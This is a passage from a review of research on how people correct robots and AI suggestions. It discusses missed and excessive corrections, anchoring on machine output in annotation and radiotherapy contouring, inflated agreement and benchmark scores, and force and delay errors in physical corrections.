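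If the labels are wrong, the reversal largely disappears. In that case, people missed more of the good robot's failures, as the trust account predicts, and made unnecessary corrections to both robots about equally often. Only the timing data would then support the explanation based on expectations.

Based on these figures, Wang and colleagues recommend that learners rely less on the absence of a correction when the robot is highly competent. This advice follows from the published figures of 4.1% and 7.1%, but under either version of the table, an uncorrected attempt was far more likely to be a success if the good robot had made it.

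The advice could still hold in a narrower sense. Silence changes the odds of failure according to a simple rule:

odds after silence = odds before × m/(1 − u)

where m is the missed correction rate and u is the unnecessary correction rate. With the labels swapped, silence divides the odds of failure by about 23 for the poor robot and 13 for the good one. It is then weaker evidence about the good robot, although the learner still ends up more confident in that robot because it started with a better record. With the published labels, silence divides the odds by about 9 and 32, and the advice fails in this sense as well.

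The weak link between effort and precision mentioned earlier also comes from this study. Wang and colleagues measured how close the gripper was to the correct position and angle when the person let go, and compared this with the force the person had applied over time. The correlation was positive in all six groups but ranged only from 0.01 to 0.18, where 1 is a perfect relationship. Only two of the six correlations are distinguishable from zero by the usual 5% standard, both with the poor robot. Even at 0.18, effort accounts for about 3% of the variation in how corrections rank on precision. Wang and colleagues still take the results as support for a trade-off between effort and precision.

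### Checking an AI's suggestions

Much larger samples are available in annotation, where people often check labels that a machine has suggested. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a suggested value for a particular year and "scope", a category such as direct emissions or emissions from purchased electricity. The person marked the value as correct or incorrect. (The paper calls missed corrections "undercorrection" and unnecessary ones "overcorrection".)

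The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, which let them control the errors, but presented them on screen as an AI's. Some suggestions gave a value for the wrong year and some for the wrong scope. Others contained a mistake in the number itself, such as two swapped digits, or broke the rules about which values count. The rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

The researchers randomly varied three conditions. Some people had to type in the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as incorrect, while others only had to mark it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Some people could earn a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

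Correcting takes more effort when people have to type a value, which corresponds to a larger c in the rule above. As the rule predicts, people corrected less, missing more errors but also making fewer unnecessary corrections. Accuracy didn't fall. In the raw comparison it was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and in a regression that adjusted for people's characteristics and time on the task, it was unchanged. The paper's abstract still presents the drop in corrections as a loss, stating that the requirement reduced engagement and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

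Accuracy can stay the same because the two effects offset each other. If there are four wrong suggestions for every three right ones, a rise of 3 percentage points in the missed correction rate cancels out a fall of 4 points in the unnecessary correction rate. The typing requirement seems to have made people more reluctant to answer "incorrect" without making them worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Similarly, people in the dot experiments needed more evidence to give the answer that took more effort.

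The bonus made no meaningful difference to any measure, perhaps because it was small and few people could win it. People who began with three wrong suggestions accepted and rejected later ones at about the same rates as people who began with three right ones. This seems to conflict with the idea that a machine's record affects how closely people check it. However, three tables are a short record, and anyone who didn't notice the early errors had no reason to lose trust.

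Annotators' existing views of AI predicted how they behaved. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views corrected more suggestions. They made more unnecessary corrections but missed fewer errors, and they were more accurate overall. The pattern remained after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. They describe attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance, but they measured them for fewer than half of the annotators. They also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so some other trait that sceptical people share could be responsible.

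The kind of error affected how many errors people caught much more than the typing requirement or the bonus did. People caught 82% of the mistakes in the number itself and about 77% of the values from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules to recognise. Lack of knowledge also led to unnecessary corrections. One suggestion was technically correct, but recognising this required knowing about two methods of calculating emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of people handled it correctly.

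Asking more people doesn't fix errors of this kind. If five annotators each have an independent 82% chance of catching a mistake, a majority will catch it 96% of the time. If each has a 31% chance, a majority will catch it only 18% of the time. A learner that treats agreement among annotators as a sign of quality would then become more confident in the wrong values.

Beck and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without suggestions, so their results can't show whether people missed the rule-based errors because of the suggested number or would have made the same mistake without it.

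### What silence can tell a learner

People sometimes see a flaw and leave it uncorrected. In *OmniScribble*, Trinh, To and Le (2026) studied a program that animates drawings. Its AI first proposes which pen strokes belong to each object and then how each object should move. At each stage, the user can accept the proposal, repair it by hand or ask for a new one. Eight people accepted 27 of 32 proposals straight away.

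In interviews, participants said they accepted some imperfect proposals because a better result wasn't worth the extra wait. Sometimes they expected the program to smooth out small flaws in the final animation, and sometimes they liked an unexpected movement. People typically spent 37 seconds on a movement they accepted at once and 93 seconds on one they repaired or regenerated, though the second figure comes from only four cases. Trinh and colleagues do not report how many of the 27 accepted proposals were imperfect, so the study shows that people knowingly accept imperfect results but not how often.

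When people behave this way, a robot can still infer a range for their ideal from silence, but not an exact value. Suppose the robot carries the mug at 12 cm and the person has a correction threshold of 2 cm. If they notice the height and do nothing, their ideal could be anywhere from 10 to 14 cm. A hundred silent trips at 12 cm would not narrow this range, as long as the threshold stays the same. A learner that takes each trip as approval of exactly 12 cm will become more and more certain of a height that may be up to 2 cm off. To learn more from silence, it would have to try other heights and see which ones the person also leaves alone.

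We can infer even less from silence at a single moment. Teegavarapu and colleagues found almost no difference in quality between the robot's actions when people stepped in and when they didn't. Whether a person intervenes at a given moment is therefore poor evidence of how good the robot's latest action was.

People also delay corrections. In the larger dataset behind the 2026 timing paper, Wang and colleagues found that many corrections came very late in the motion. They left early corrections out of the analysis because these made up only 6.5% of the data. People corrected 48% of attempts overall, so the lack of an early correction lowers the chance of a later one by only a few percentage points.

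To interpret the absence of a correction, a learner needs estimates of the missed and unnecessary correction rates. Researchers could measure these rates in the robot and emissions experiments because they had the right answers, which a learner in ordinary use lacks. Beck and colleagues suggest planting errors throughout a task to see whether people detect them. The share that people miss would give an estimate of m, but only for errors of the same kind. Suppose that half of the suggested values are wrong and that people accept 80% of the right ones. If the planted errors were all swapped digits, the learner would estimate that an uncorrected value has an 18% chance of being wrong. If the machine's real errors came from misapplying the rules, the actual chance would be 46%, only slightly below the 50% chance before anyone checked the value.

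## Anchoring on the machine's output

In the emissions experiment, the suggested values may have changed what looked right to the annotators. *Anchoring* is a shift in a person's own judgement towards a value they have already seen. In a correction, that value is the machine's output.

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described anchoring as a shortcut for estimating numbers in which people start from a value at hand and adjust it, usually by too little. In the best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Although the wheel gave no information about the answer, the medians differed by 20 points, more than a third of the 55-point gap between the starting values.

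Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) summarise the later research in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*. Both informative and uninformative anchors affect people, and they affect experts too, though less strongly.

The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich developed one explanation, which is that people stop adjusting as soon as they reach a plausible value. Someone who thinks the best height for the mug is between 8 and 12 cm would lower it from 30 cm to 12 cm, or raise it from 2 cm to 8 cm. On this account, the remaining error depends on how unsure the person is, and hardly at all on how far off the machine was.

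### Three explanations for stopping short

Anchoring and saving effort can produce the same error. Suppose the ideal height is 10 cm and a person lowers the mug from 30 cm to 20 cm. If they stopped to save effort, they know the mug is still too high and would lower it further if pushing took no effort. A person who anchored on 30 cm would still stop at 20 cm, because that height looks right to them.

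A third person might stop at 20 cm for a good reason. If they are unsure what height is best and the robot is usually about right, then the robot's choice is evidence. They should move the mug only part of the way towards their own first guess. This is *rational weighting*. Let y be the height the person would have chosen without seeing the robot's choice, x0. If both are right on average and their errors are independent, the most accurate way to combine them is

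x1 = x0 + w(y − x0), where w = s_M² / (s_M² + s_P²)

Here s_M and s_P are the typical errors (standard deviations) of the machine and the person. Because y equals the ideal on average, w is also the person's average correction gain. If both typical errors are 3 cm, the gain should be 0.5, and the result will typically be off by 2.1 cm, less than either alone. A person who is twice as accurate as the machine should have a gain of 0.8, and one who is half as accurate should have a gain of 0.2.

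The three causes can also act together. If anchoring moves a person's judgement halfway to the machine's output, and an effort penalty of λ = 1 makes them correct the output only halfway to that judgement, their gain is 0.25.

Someone who weights the machine's output correctly, as in rational weighting, will do at least as well on average as they would have from scratch. Someone who is anchored or saving effort can do worse. Anchoring can reduce accuracy because a bad output may influence the person as much as a good one.

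### Correcting outlines of the bladder

One of the few direct measurements of the correction gain comes from radiotherapy for cancer, which aims radiation at a target that physicians outline on a scan. The bladder changes shape from day to day, so some hospitals use software to redraw the outline at each session. A physician corrects the new outline before treatment.

In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) simulated this step with 13 physicians at University Hospital Essen. Each case consisted of two scans of the same patient. The first showed the correct outline, and the second showed that outline after one of three methods had transferred it. One method bent the outline to fit the bladder and rectum, another also used image brightness, and the third copied the outline without changing its shape.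 The physicians had to adjust the outline on the second scan until it matched the anatomy on the first. The plan was for each physician to correct ten cases three times over three sessions, starting from a different method's outline each time. They didn't know which method had produced each outline.

The researchers scored the corrections on 13 short segments where the first two methods disagreed by more than 5 mm. Each segment lay near a landmark, such as the pubic bone, so the researchers could line up the two scans locally and copy the original outline across as a reference for the correct position. The score was the average distance between the corrected segment and this reference.

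In 151 of 169 comparisons (89%) between the two methods' outlines, the one that started further from the reference was still further from it after the physicians' corrections. If the physicians had removed the whole error each time, only chance would have decided which outline ended up closer. They moved the worse outline further than the better one in only 119 of the 169 comparisons.

The order alone doesn't reveal how much error remained, because someone who removed 90% of every error could also leave the worse outline slightly worse. For that, the researchers fitted a line relating the error after correction to the error before it, giving inward and outward errors opposite signs. The line had a slope of 0.70:

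error after ≈ 0.70 × error before

The slope would be 0 if the starting outline made no difference to the result, and 1 if the physicians, on average, removed none of the error. At 0.70, an outline that started 10 mm too far out would typically finish 7 mm too far out. The correction gain is 1 minus the slope, or 0.30. Individual corrections varied around the line with a standard deviation of 2 mm.

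The slopes for individual physicians ranged from 0.43 to 1.03. The best physician had a gain of 0.57, while the worst removed essentially none of the error. Physicians with more than two years of outlining experience had slopes about 0.12 to 0.13 lower than those with less, but those with more than four years did no better than those with two to four.

Pooling the physicians' work didn't solve the problem. The researchers used an algorithm to merge the corrected outlines into a consensus for each segment and starting method. The consensus slope was 0.62, statistically indistinguishable from 0.70. The physicians tended to err in the same direction, towards the outline they had started from.

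Radiotherapy normally treats a safety margin around the target, which can compensate for some of the remaining error. With a 3 mm margin, 23% of the volumes that the consensus outlines still missed would have received too little radiation, compared with 8% with a 7 mm margin. But a wider margin exposes more healthy tissue to radiation.

All the physicians worked at one hospital, and the main results rest on 13 segments that the researchers picked because the two methods disagreed about them. Such large disagreements are unusual, and over the rest of the outline the methods typically differed by 1.8 mm. The researchers had no reference there, but full correction would have brought the two methods' outlines together. About 75% of the gap remained after the physicians' corrections, so the choice of segments probably doesn't explain the low gain. An inaccurate reference doesn't explain it either,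 because this second comparison didn't use one.

The cause is harder to establish. Guberina and colleagues attribute the result to automation bias, meaning that people accept a machine's output too readily. But each of the three explanations could produce a gain of 0.3:

| Explanation | What would produce a gain of 0.3 | How the person would see the result |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | An effort cost of λ = 2.3 | Still wrong, but not worth more work |
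| Anchoring | A judgement that shifts 70% of the way to the software's outline | Right |
| Rational weighting | A typical error about 1.5 times the software's | The best available guess |

The physicians had at most 100 minutes for ten cases, so they may have been saving effort. They also had reason to be unsure, because the target includes tissue that may contain microscopic cancer, and its edge doesn't strictly follow anything visible on a scan. The study did not measure how accurately they would have drawn the same segments without the software, so we can't tell whether they relied on it too much.

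### Correcting compared with starting from scratch

Other experiments have included that comparison. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) asked two oncologists, each with more than ten years' experience, to outline the prostate and nearby organs by hand. At least two months later, the same oncologists corrected outlines drawn by software. Three experts agreed on a reference outline for each patient, and the researchers scored overlap with it from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match).

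| Structure | Software alone | Drawn by hand (first, second oncologist) | Corrected from software (first, second oncologist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 0.74 | 0.85, 0.83 | 0.81, 0.80 |
| Rectum | 0.75 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.81, 0.86 |
| Bladder | 0.93 | 0.93, 0.91 | 0.94, 0.94 |

For the bladder, where the software was already about as accurate as the oncologists, correcting its outline worked at least as well as drawing a new one. For the prostate, the corrected outlines were better than the software's but worse than the ones the oncologists drew themselves. The oncologists would not have lost accuracy if they had given the software's outline the right weight, so they seem to have relied on it even where it was clearly worse than their own.

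The comparison involves only two people, and the experts who made the reference may have shared the oncologists' habits of drawing by hand. Arjmandi and colleagues also suggest that the oncologists may have accepted outlines they knew were imperfect but considered good enough. This would have been a reasonable way to save effort, since when the researchers made a new treatment plan for each outline, every plan met the hospital's criteria. The researchers propose interviewing physicians afterwards to find out.

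The best evidence that a good starting point does little harm comes from Casati, Piffer and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool*. Their software outlined the male pelvis by adapting outlines from the most similar of 55 earlier patients. Experienced oncologists outlined six patients by hand, which took 35.5 minutes on average, and also corrected the software's outlines, which took 19.5. Four of them later judged their own hand-drawn and corrected outlines, mixed with some by colleagues, without knowing who had drawn each outline or how.

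Across 96 pairs, the oncologists accepted 89 of the corrected outlines and 85 of those drawn by hand. The difference favoured the corrected outlines but was not significant (p = 0.39). If starting from the software's outlines had made many of the corrected ones unacceptable, this test would probably have shown it.

The test was much less sensitive to small shifts. An oncologist may accept an outline that is 2 mm off as readily as an exact one. In 84 of the 96 pairs, the two outlines received the same verdict, which left only 12 pairs to distinguish the methods. At least ten of those would have had to favor the same method for the difference to be significant. The software's initial outlines were also good, overlapping with expert outlines by 0.83 to 0.96 on the same scale in the team's earlier work. Even with a gain of 0.3, a physician who starts from a 1 mm error leaves only 0.7 mm of it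 uncorrected. So anchoring could have been just as strong in this study as in the bladder study without doing visible harm.

An annotator can't adjust a label partway, so anchoring on a label shows up as a missed correction. In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) had two annotators label the words in 50 sentences from newspaper articles as nouns, adjectives and so on, starting from scratch. Later the annotators corrected a program's labels for the same sentences. A version of the program with 96.4% accuracy had labelled half of the sentences, and a version with 81.6% accuracy had labelled the rest.

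The good version raised the weaker annotator's accuracy from 94.1% to 97.1% and left the stronger annotator's almost unchanged. The poor version raised the weaker annotator's accuracy from 94.6% to 95.2% but lowered the stronger annotator's from 98.1% to 95.8%. That drop amounts to about 12 words, so it is weak evidence on its own.

Fort and Sagot describe the stronger annotator's new mistakes as so obvious that only a lapse in concentration could explain them. Both annotators said they had concentrated harder when they worked without the program's labels. This suggests a mechanism that none of the three explanations quite captures, in which the annotator skims past a wrong label without ever forming their own view to weigh it against.

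Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff found in *Pre-annotation Matters* that annotators of an Alsatian dialect adjusted their correction effort to how good the program's labels seemed. This is sensible, but it depends on noticing when the labels are poor.

### Agreement that comes from the anchor

When annotators all correct the same output, their agreement can rise simply because they started from that output, yet researchers often treat agreement as a sign of quality. If two people have the same gain g, their corrected outputs differ by only g times the difference between their own judgements.

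Suppose one physician would place a boundary 2 mm too far in and another would place it 2 mm too far out, but both start from a software boundary that is 10 mm too far out. With a gain of 0.3, each closes 30% of the gap between the software's boundary and their own, so they leave it 6.4 mm and 7.6 mm too far out, respectively. Their disagreement shrinks from 4 mm to 1.2 mm, but the average of their boundaries moves from the correct position to 7 mm too far out.

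In the prostate study, the overlap between the two oncologists' outlines also rose, from 0.78 to 0.89, when they corrected the software's version, even though each oncologist's overlap with the reference fell. In Fort and Sagot's experiment, agreement rose from 0.947 to 0.983 with the good labelling program, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The annotators' mistakes also changed. The stronger annotator made scattered errors when working alone, but with the program's help more often labelled past participles as adjectives, as the program itself tended to do.

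Agreement is poor evidence of accuracy when everyone has seen the same suggestion, but a rise in agreement doesn't prove that the results are wrong. Agreement also rose in the pelvic study, where the corrected outlines were at least as acceptable as the others. Berzak and colleagues add that a suggestion can create false disagreement if one person follows it and the other doesn't.

A shared anchor also makes the machine look better. Developers often test a program against labels that people produced by correcting a program's output, so the test may partly measure how closely people followed that output. Berzak and colleagues demonstrated this with two *parsers*, programs that analyse the grammatical structure of a sentence. Five trained students worked on 360 sentences by learners of English. For each sentence, one student labelled the grammar from scratch and a second corrected that work.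 Two others each corrected the output of a different parser. The students making corrections didn't know whether a person or a program had produced the labels.

The researchers had three answer keys for the same sentences. The parsers, Turbo and RBG, scored very differently depending on the key. Each score is the percentage of words that a parser attached to the right word with the right grammatical relation.

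| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected from a person's labels | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Corrected from Turbo's labels | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Corrected from RBG's labels | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers scored almost equally on the first answer key. Each clearly outscored the other on the key that people had made by correcting its own output. Each also scored two to three points higher on the key made from the other's output than on the first key, because the two parsers shared some mistakes or conventions. A company that built its answer key by correcting its own parser's output would conclude that its parser was better.

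Every line contained a mark. The reviewers had to either delete it to approve all the labels on that line or type their corrections after it, so they could not accept a label merely by overlooking it. Correcting a label still took more typing than approving one, and that extra effort could explain part of the effect.

The fifth student judged disagreements between the keys without knowing the source of each label, and the students took turns in this role. They preferred the person-based key in 57–64% of cases. This comparison somewhat favors the person-based key, since two people had worked on it and only one on each of the others. Judges preferred the person-based label in 74–85% of cases when only one parser had proposed the label that the reviewer approved, but in only 52–58% when both had. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people review only the labels on which several parsers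 agree, and annotate the rest from scratch.

Language models produce the same inflation on a larger scale. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccination in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic. The 20 labels for the New York excerpts included "mistrust or skepticism" and "getting back to normal", and more than one was often defensible. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

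Without suggestions, a majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels that the language model GPT-4 had assigned. When annotators could see the model's labels, this rose to 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The share of its labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. A model's F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of its labels are right with how many of the right labels it finds. For the same set of labels, GPT-4's score was 0.47 when measured against the unassisted majority and 0.79 against the majority who had seen its suggestions.

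The suggestions also changed what a researcher would have concluded about the community. Unassisted annotators identified "basing decisions on data" as a motive for vaccination in 4 of 200 excerpts, while annotators who saw the model's suggestions identified it in 19.

Physical effort doesn't explain this well, because in most versions of the experiment the suggestions appeared as a line of text and annotators still had to select every label themselves. They also took longer than people without suggestions, although an extra question about the suggestions' quality accounts for some of the extra time. They may have been avoiding the mental effort of interpreting a long list of labels. They may also have been weighing the suggestions rationally, since crowdworkers who are unsure what a label means can reasonably treat a suggestion as a clue. Those who saw suggestions reported understanding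 the task better. Even so, the labels of five people who defer to the same model are not independent.

### When only the person knows the answer

Rational weighting is a much weaker explanation when people are deciding how they want to sound. A machine may know more than they do about anatomy or grammar, but it has no special knowledge of their personal style. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 81 people writing texts such as wedding vows, eulogies and apologies. Participants wrote two texts from scratch. For four others, they gave a language model notes and edited its draft until it reflected their own style. The researchers found no sign that the model had picked up people's styles from their notes.

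The researchers measured style with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts by the same author tend to get similar lists. Editing moved the drafts towards the person's own style and away from the model's. The edits were often personal. One replaced "cozy" with "comfortable", and another added language from a traditional Church of England eulogy. But the finished texts were still much closer to the model's style than to the person's. They also resembled one another more than the texts people had written alone did.

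Participants didn't notice this gap. On average, they rated the edited texts as just as representative of their style as the ones they had written from scratch. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.24) with the program's measurements.

If people had stopped editing only to save effort, they should have noticed that the result didn't sound like them. Their satisfaction fits anchoring better, since the draft may have shifted their sense of what sounded right. But the program may instead be detecting patterns that people neither notice nor consider part of their style. The samples of each person's own writing also came from different tasks, and someone's condolence letter might differ from their wedding vows even if they wrote both alone. Baumler and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in tasks may have made the edited texts look less personal than they were.

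An anchor can also affect what people want to say. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and it was instructed to take either a positive or a critical view. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, while those with the positive one wrote more about global connections.

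Part of this is copying, since people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it. But the assistant also influenced the sentences they wrote themselves. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that a person would write about it in their own words by 1.65. The assistant based its suggestions on what people had already written, so some people would have raised the same topic anyway. The assistants were also deliberately one-sided, and a more neutral one might have less effect.

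In a separate set of 19 interviews, people watched replays of their own sessions and explained their choices. When a suggestion appeared, many had stopped developing their own ideas and started asking themselves whether they agreed with it. They still felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. Some who disagreed with a suggestion went on to argue against it, and so wrote about a topic the assistant chose. A learner therefore can't recover what people would have written unaided just by discarding the suggestions they accepted.

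## Overshoot and unintended changes

Saving effort and anchoring both make corrections too small, but a correction can also overshoot, with a gain above 1, or cause an unintended change, such as tilting a mug that only needed lowering. The gain describes only the feature the person meant to change, so a push can have a gain of 1 and still mislead the robot about how upright the mug should be.

### Pressing too hard

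People misjudge their own force when they can't see its effect. In *A Pavlovian account for paradoxical effects of motivation on controlling response vigour* (2019), Oudiette, Vinckier and colleagues asked 24 people to squeeze a handgrip with 20%, 45% or 70% of their maximum force. A bar on a screen showed them how hard they were squeezing during training, but not during the test. In a second experiment, 26 other people also had to reach their peak force at a set moment.

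| Target force | Average force produced | Average force produced when timing also mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.7% | 27.5% |
| 45% | 45.9% | 48.4% |
| 70% | 63.9% | 67.1% |

Participants pressed at 27.5% for a target of 20%, a gain of about 1.4 measured from a relaxed hand. Their gain for the highest target was 0.96, a shortfall small enough to be chance. An effort penalty can't explain the overshoot at the low target, because pressing less would have been both easier and more accurate.

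Part of the pattern is a drift towards the middle. The longer people went without seeing their force, the more they exceeded the low target and fell short of the high one, as if they were forgetting how the targets differed. But people also pressed too hard in earlier experiments that had only one low target, so forgetting doesn't fully explain the error. People also failed to notice much of their error. In the second experiment, people who produced 27.5% reported 23.1%. During training, when they could see the bar, they adjusted their grip and hit the target every time.

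Oudiette and colleagues compare this blind spot to an earlier finding about force. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003) had six pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's fingers. A machine started each exchange with a light press on one person. The researchers told each person to match the force they had just felt, and neither knew what the other had been told. The force rose by an average of 38% per turn, which compounds to a thirteenfold increase over eight turns.

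In a further experiment, 12 people felt a machine press on one finger and then tried to reproduce that force on the same finger with their other hand. They pressed too hard when they pushed directly, but were much more accurate when they controlled the machine with a joystick. Shergill and colleagues conclude that the brain predicts the touch a person's own movements will cause and weakens the sensation.

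In *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in about 120 people. For the same target force, participants pressed 1.61 times as hard directly as through a slider. In another dataset, the ratio was 1.45 for young adults and 1.97 for older ones. The excess grew in proportion to the force, so the ratio was roughly constant within each group. Even with the slider, people's memory of a force drifted towards the average of recent ones, which could also explain some of the drift in the handgrip experiment.

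Misjudging force matters when robots learn from how hard people push. The update rule for physical corrections assumes that the path a person wants differs from the robot's plan in proportion to the force they apply. If they push 1.6 times as hard as they think they are pushing, the learner will infer a change 1.6 times as large. With a stiff arm, the same push could appear too small when judged by movement and too large when judged by force. The arm might move only half as far as the person wants, while the learner infers from the force that they want it to go further than they do.

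However, nobody has shown that the ratio of 1.6 applies when people correct robots. Someone correcting a robot isn't trying to match a force they have just felt, and they can usually watch the arm.

Blindfolded people can overshoot a position as well as a force. In *Wrist Proprioception* (Marini, Squeri and colleagues, 2016), a robot turned 24 people's wrists to an angle 16° to 32° from the neutral position, held them there for three seconds and moved them away. People then tried to return to the same angle. They went 2.36° too far on average when they started from neutral, as the robot had, but only 0.44° too far when they started from a different place each time, which was well within the margin of error.

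Marini and colleagues take this as evidence that people remember how far the wrist moved as well as where it ended up. Varying the starting position reduced the bias but increased the scatter, and the typical error rose from 4.65° to 5.76°. Varied starts might still be better for a learner with many corrections, because averaging reduces the scatter but not the bias.

These results may not conflict with the experiments in which people stopped short when they couldn't see their hand. The proposed cause of stopping short was a mismatch between sight and the felt position of the arm, but Marini's participants saw nothing and had only felt the target.

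### Delay between a push and its result

Watching the arm helps less if the picture arrives late. Suppose someone steers a remote robot at speed v towards a target at distance D, and the video runs behind by a delay d. If they stop when they see the arm reach the target, it has already gone further by v × d. The gain is therefore

g = 1 + vd/D

An arm moving at 10 cm per second with a delay of 0.4 seconds goes 4 cm too far. A 20 cm correction therefore becomes 24 cm, a gain of 1.2, and a 5 cm correction becomes 9 cm, a gain of 1.8. Someone who allows for the delay will overshoot less.

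A robot beside the person can cause the same problem if its software responds slowly. Suppose each tenth of a second of pushing adds 0.05 to the weight on keeping the mug close to the table, and the weight needs to rise by 0.30, which takes 0.6 seconds of pushing. If the robot's new path becomes visible 0.3 seconds late, the person keeps pushing and the weight rises by 0.45.

*Spatiotemporal Context-dependent Personalized Movement Compensation in Delayed Telemanipulation* (Jiang and Chua, 2026) measured the effect in 20 people, who steered a simulated surgical instrument to targets 5 to 15 mm away with delays of 100, 250 and 400 milliseconds. The initial error grew with the delay. The researchers then scaled down each person's movements, multiplying them by the person's average furthest reach without a delay divided by their average furthest reach with one. For someone who reached 10 mm without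 a delay and 12.5 mm with it, the ratio would be 0.8, so the instrument would move 80% as far as before.

At a delay of 100 milliseconds, people needed no scaling on average, and some of them undershot. Scaling reduced the initial error at every delay, with the largest reduction at 400 milliseconds. But everyone did the scaled trials after the unscaled ones, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

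The same people later used a real robot to place rings on pegs, with delays of 250 and 400 milliseconds. The length of the delay still affected how far they missed at first, but had no detectable effect on where they finished. They seem to have corrected the initial error before ending the trial. Scaling didn't improve the accuracy of the final position, and reduced it at 250 milliseconds. A learner that uses only the final position should therefore avoid much of the overshoot, while one that uses the whole path will include it.

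A robot can also learn the detour an operator makes when overshooting a target and coming back. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) describes how operators with delayed video notice an overshoot only after it has happened, pause and then move back. The team trained robots on demonstrations that contained detours and found that the robots kept about 90% of the extra path length. Suppose an operator moves 24 cm towards a target 20 cm away, then comes back 4 cm to reach it. The path is 28 cm long, 8 cm more than needed, and a robot that keeps 90% of the excess will travel about 27 cm. The team studied demonstrations rather than corrections, but a learner that copies the whole path of a correction could copy its detour too.

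People also change how they move when there is a delay. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steering a mobile robot slowed down as the delay grew. Both speed and accuracy first dropped significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. A more cautious strategy is to make a small movement, wait for the result and then make another. *High-Level Teleoperation System for Aerial Exploration of Indoor Environments* traces this strategy to early experiments by Ferrell. It limits overshoot, but if a learner treats each small movement as a finished correction, the sequence will look like a series of undercorrections.

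With practice, people can partly cancel the effect of a delay. *State-Based Delay Representation and Its Transfer from a Game of Pong* describes earlier experiments in which delayed feedback made people reach too far until they adapted. When the researchers removed the delay without warning, people fell short. A gain measured over a slow connection may therefore be wrong once the connection improves, and people may undershoot for a while.

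### Pushing harder to be understood

In the cases so far, the person tries to put the arm in the right place and misses. Someone who sees a push as a way to teach the robot may instead push too far on purpose, exaggerating for the robot much as the legible motions in the supervision experiment exaggerated the arm's direction for people.

A comment from the first user study by Losey and colleagues suggests how someone might learn to do this. One participant said the learning robot sometimes seemed to switch modes and then do things correctly "if I pushed it hard enough". The robot had no such mode, but under its update rule a harder push does change the weights more.

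Whether an exaggerated correction is an error depends on how the learner interprets it. Suppose a person believes that the robot will adopt only a share s of any change they show it. To get the change they want, they should show it 1/s times that change. If the robot actually adopts a share a, its behaviour will change by a/s times as much as the person wanted.

Suppose a robot is carrying a mug at 30 cm and a person wants it at 20 cm. If they think the robot will move only halfway to the height they show it, they will push the mug down to 10 cm. A robot that does move halfway will then carry the mug at 20 cm, as they wanted, but one that copies the correction in full will carry it at 10 cm. Assuming that everyone exaggerates also leads to errors, because a robot that halves every correction will infer 25 cm from a person who simply puts the mug at 20 cm.

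Some learners can tolerate exaggeration because they rely less on the size of a correction. If the person wants the mug at 20 cm and pushes it from 30 cm to 15 cm, the demonstration reading gives 15 cm, which is wrong. The preference reading puts their ideal below 22.5 cm, which is true. This reading works up to a gain of 2, beyond which the corrected height is worse than the original. A learner that uses only the direction of the push infers that the ideal is below 30 cm, which stays true however far the person overshoots. This may be one reason the learner that used only directions needed fewer corrections in the robot-arm game.

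People sometimes use extra force without meaning to tell the robot anything. In the handgrip experiments, Oudiette and colleagues varied the money at stake from 5 cents to €50 and paid people more the closer they came to the target. People squeezed harder for larger sums, even when the target was low and they were already squeezing too hard. In a golf simulator, 24 other people also hit the ball further when more money was at stake, although their aim was no worse.

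The researchers interpret the extra force in the handgrip task as the result of an automatic link between expected reward and vigour. It can't have been meant to communicate anything, because no one was trying to learn from it. With the low target, it also cost participants money. They could report that they had squeezed harder for larger sums, but they didn't correct for it.

If that link also holds when people correct robots, they may push a cup harder away from an expensive laptop than from a cheap one, even if they want the same gap in both cases. A learner that interprets force as the desired distance would then leave too wide a gap. Interpreting force as a sign of how much the feature matters might better match what the person wants. But the handgrip results come from people who couldn't see how hard they were squeezing, and Oudiette and colleagues expect that visual feedback would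 make the bias easy to correct.

### Side effects of a push

A robot arm with seven joints is hard to move in just one way. Someone who pushes it down may also twist it or pull it towards themselves, and under the basic update rule the robot learns from all of these movements.

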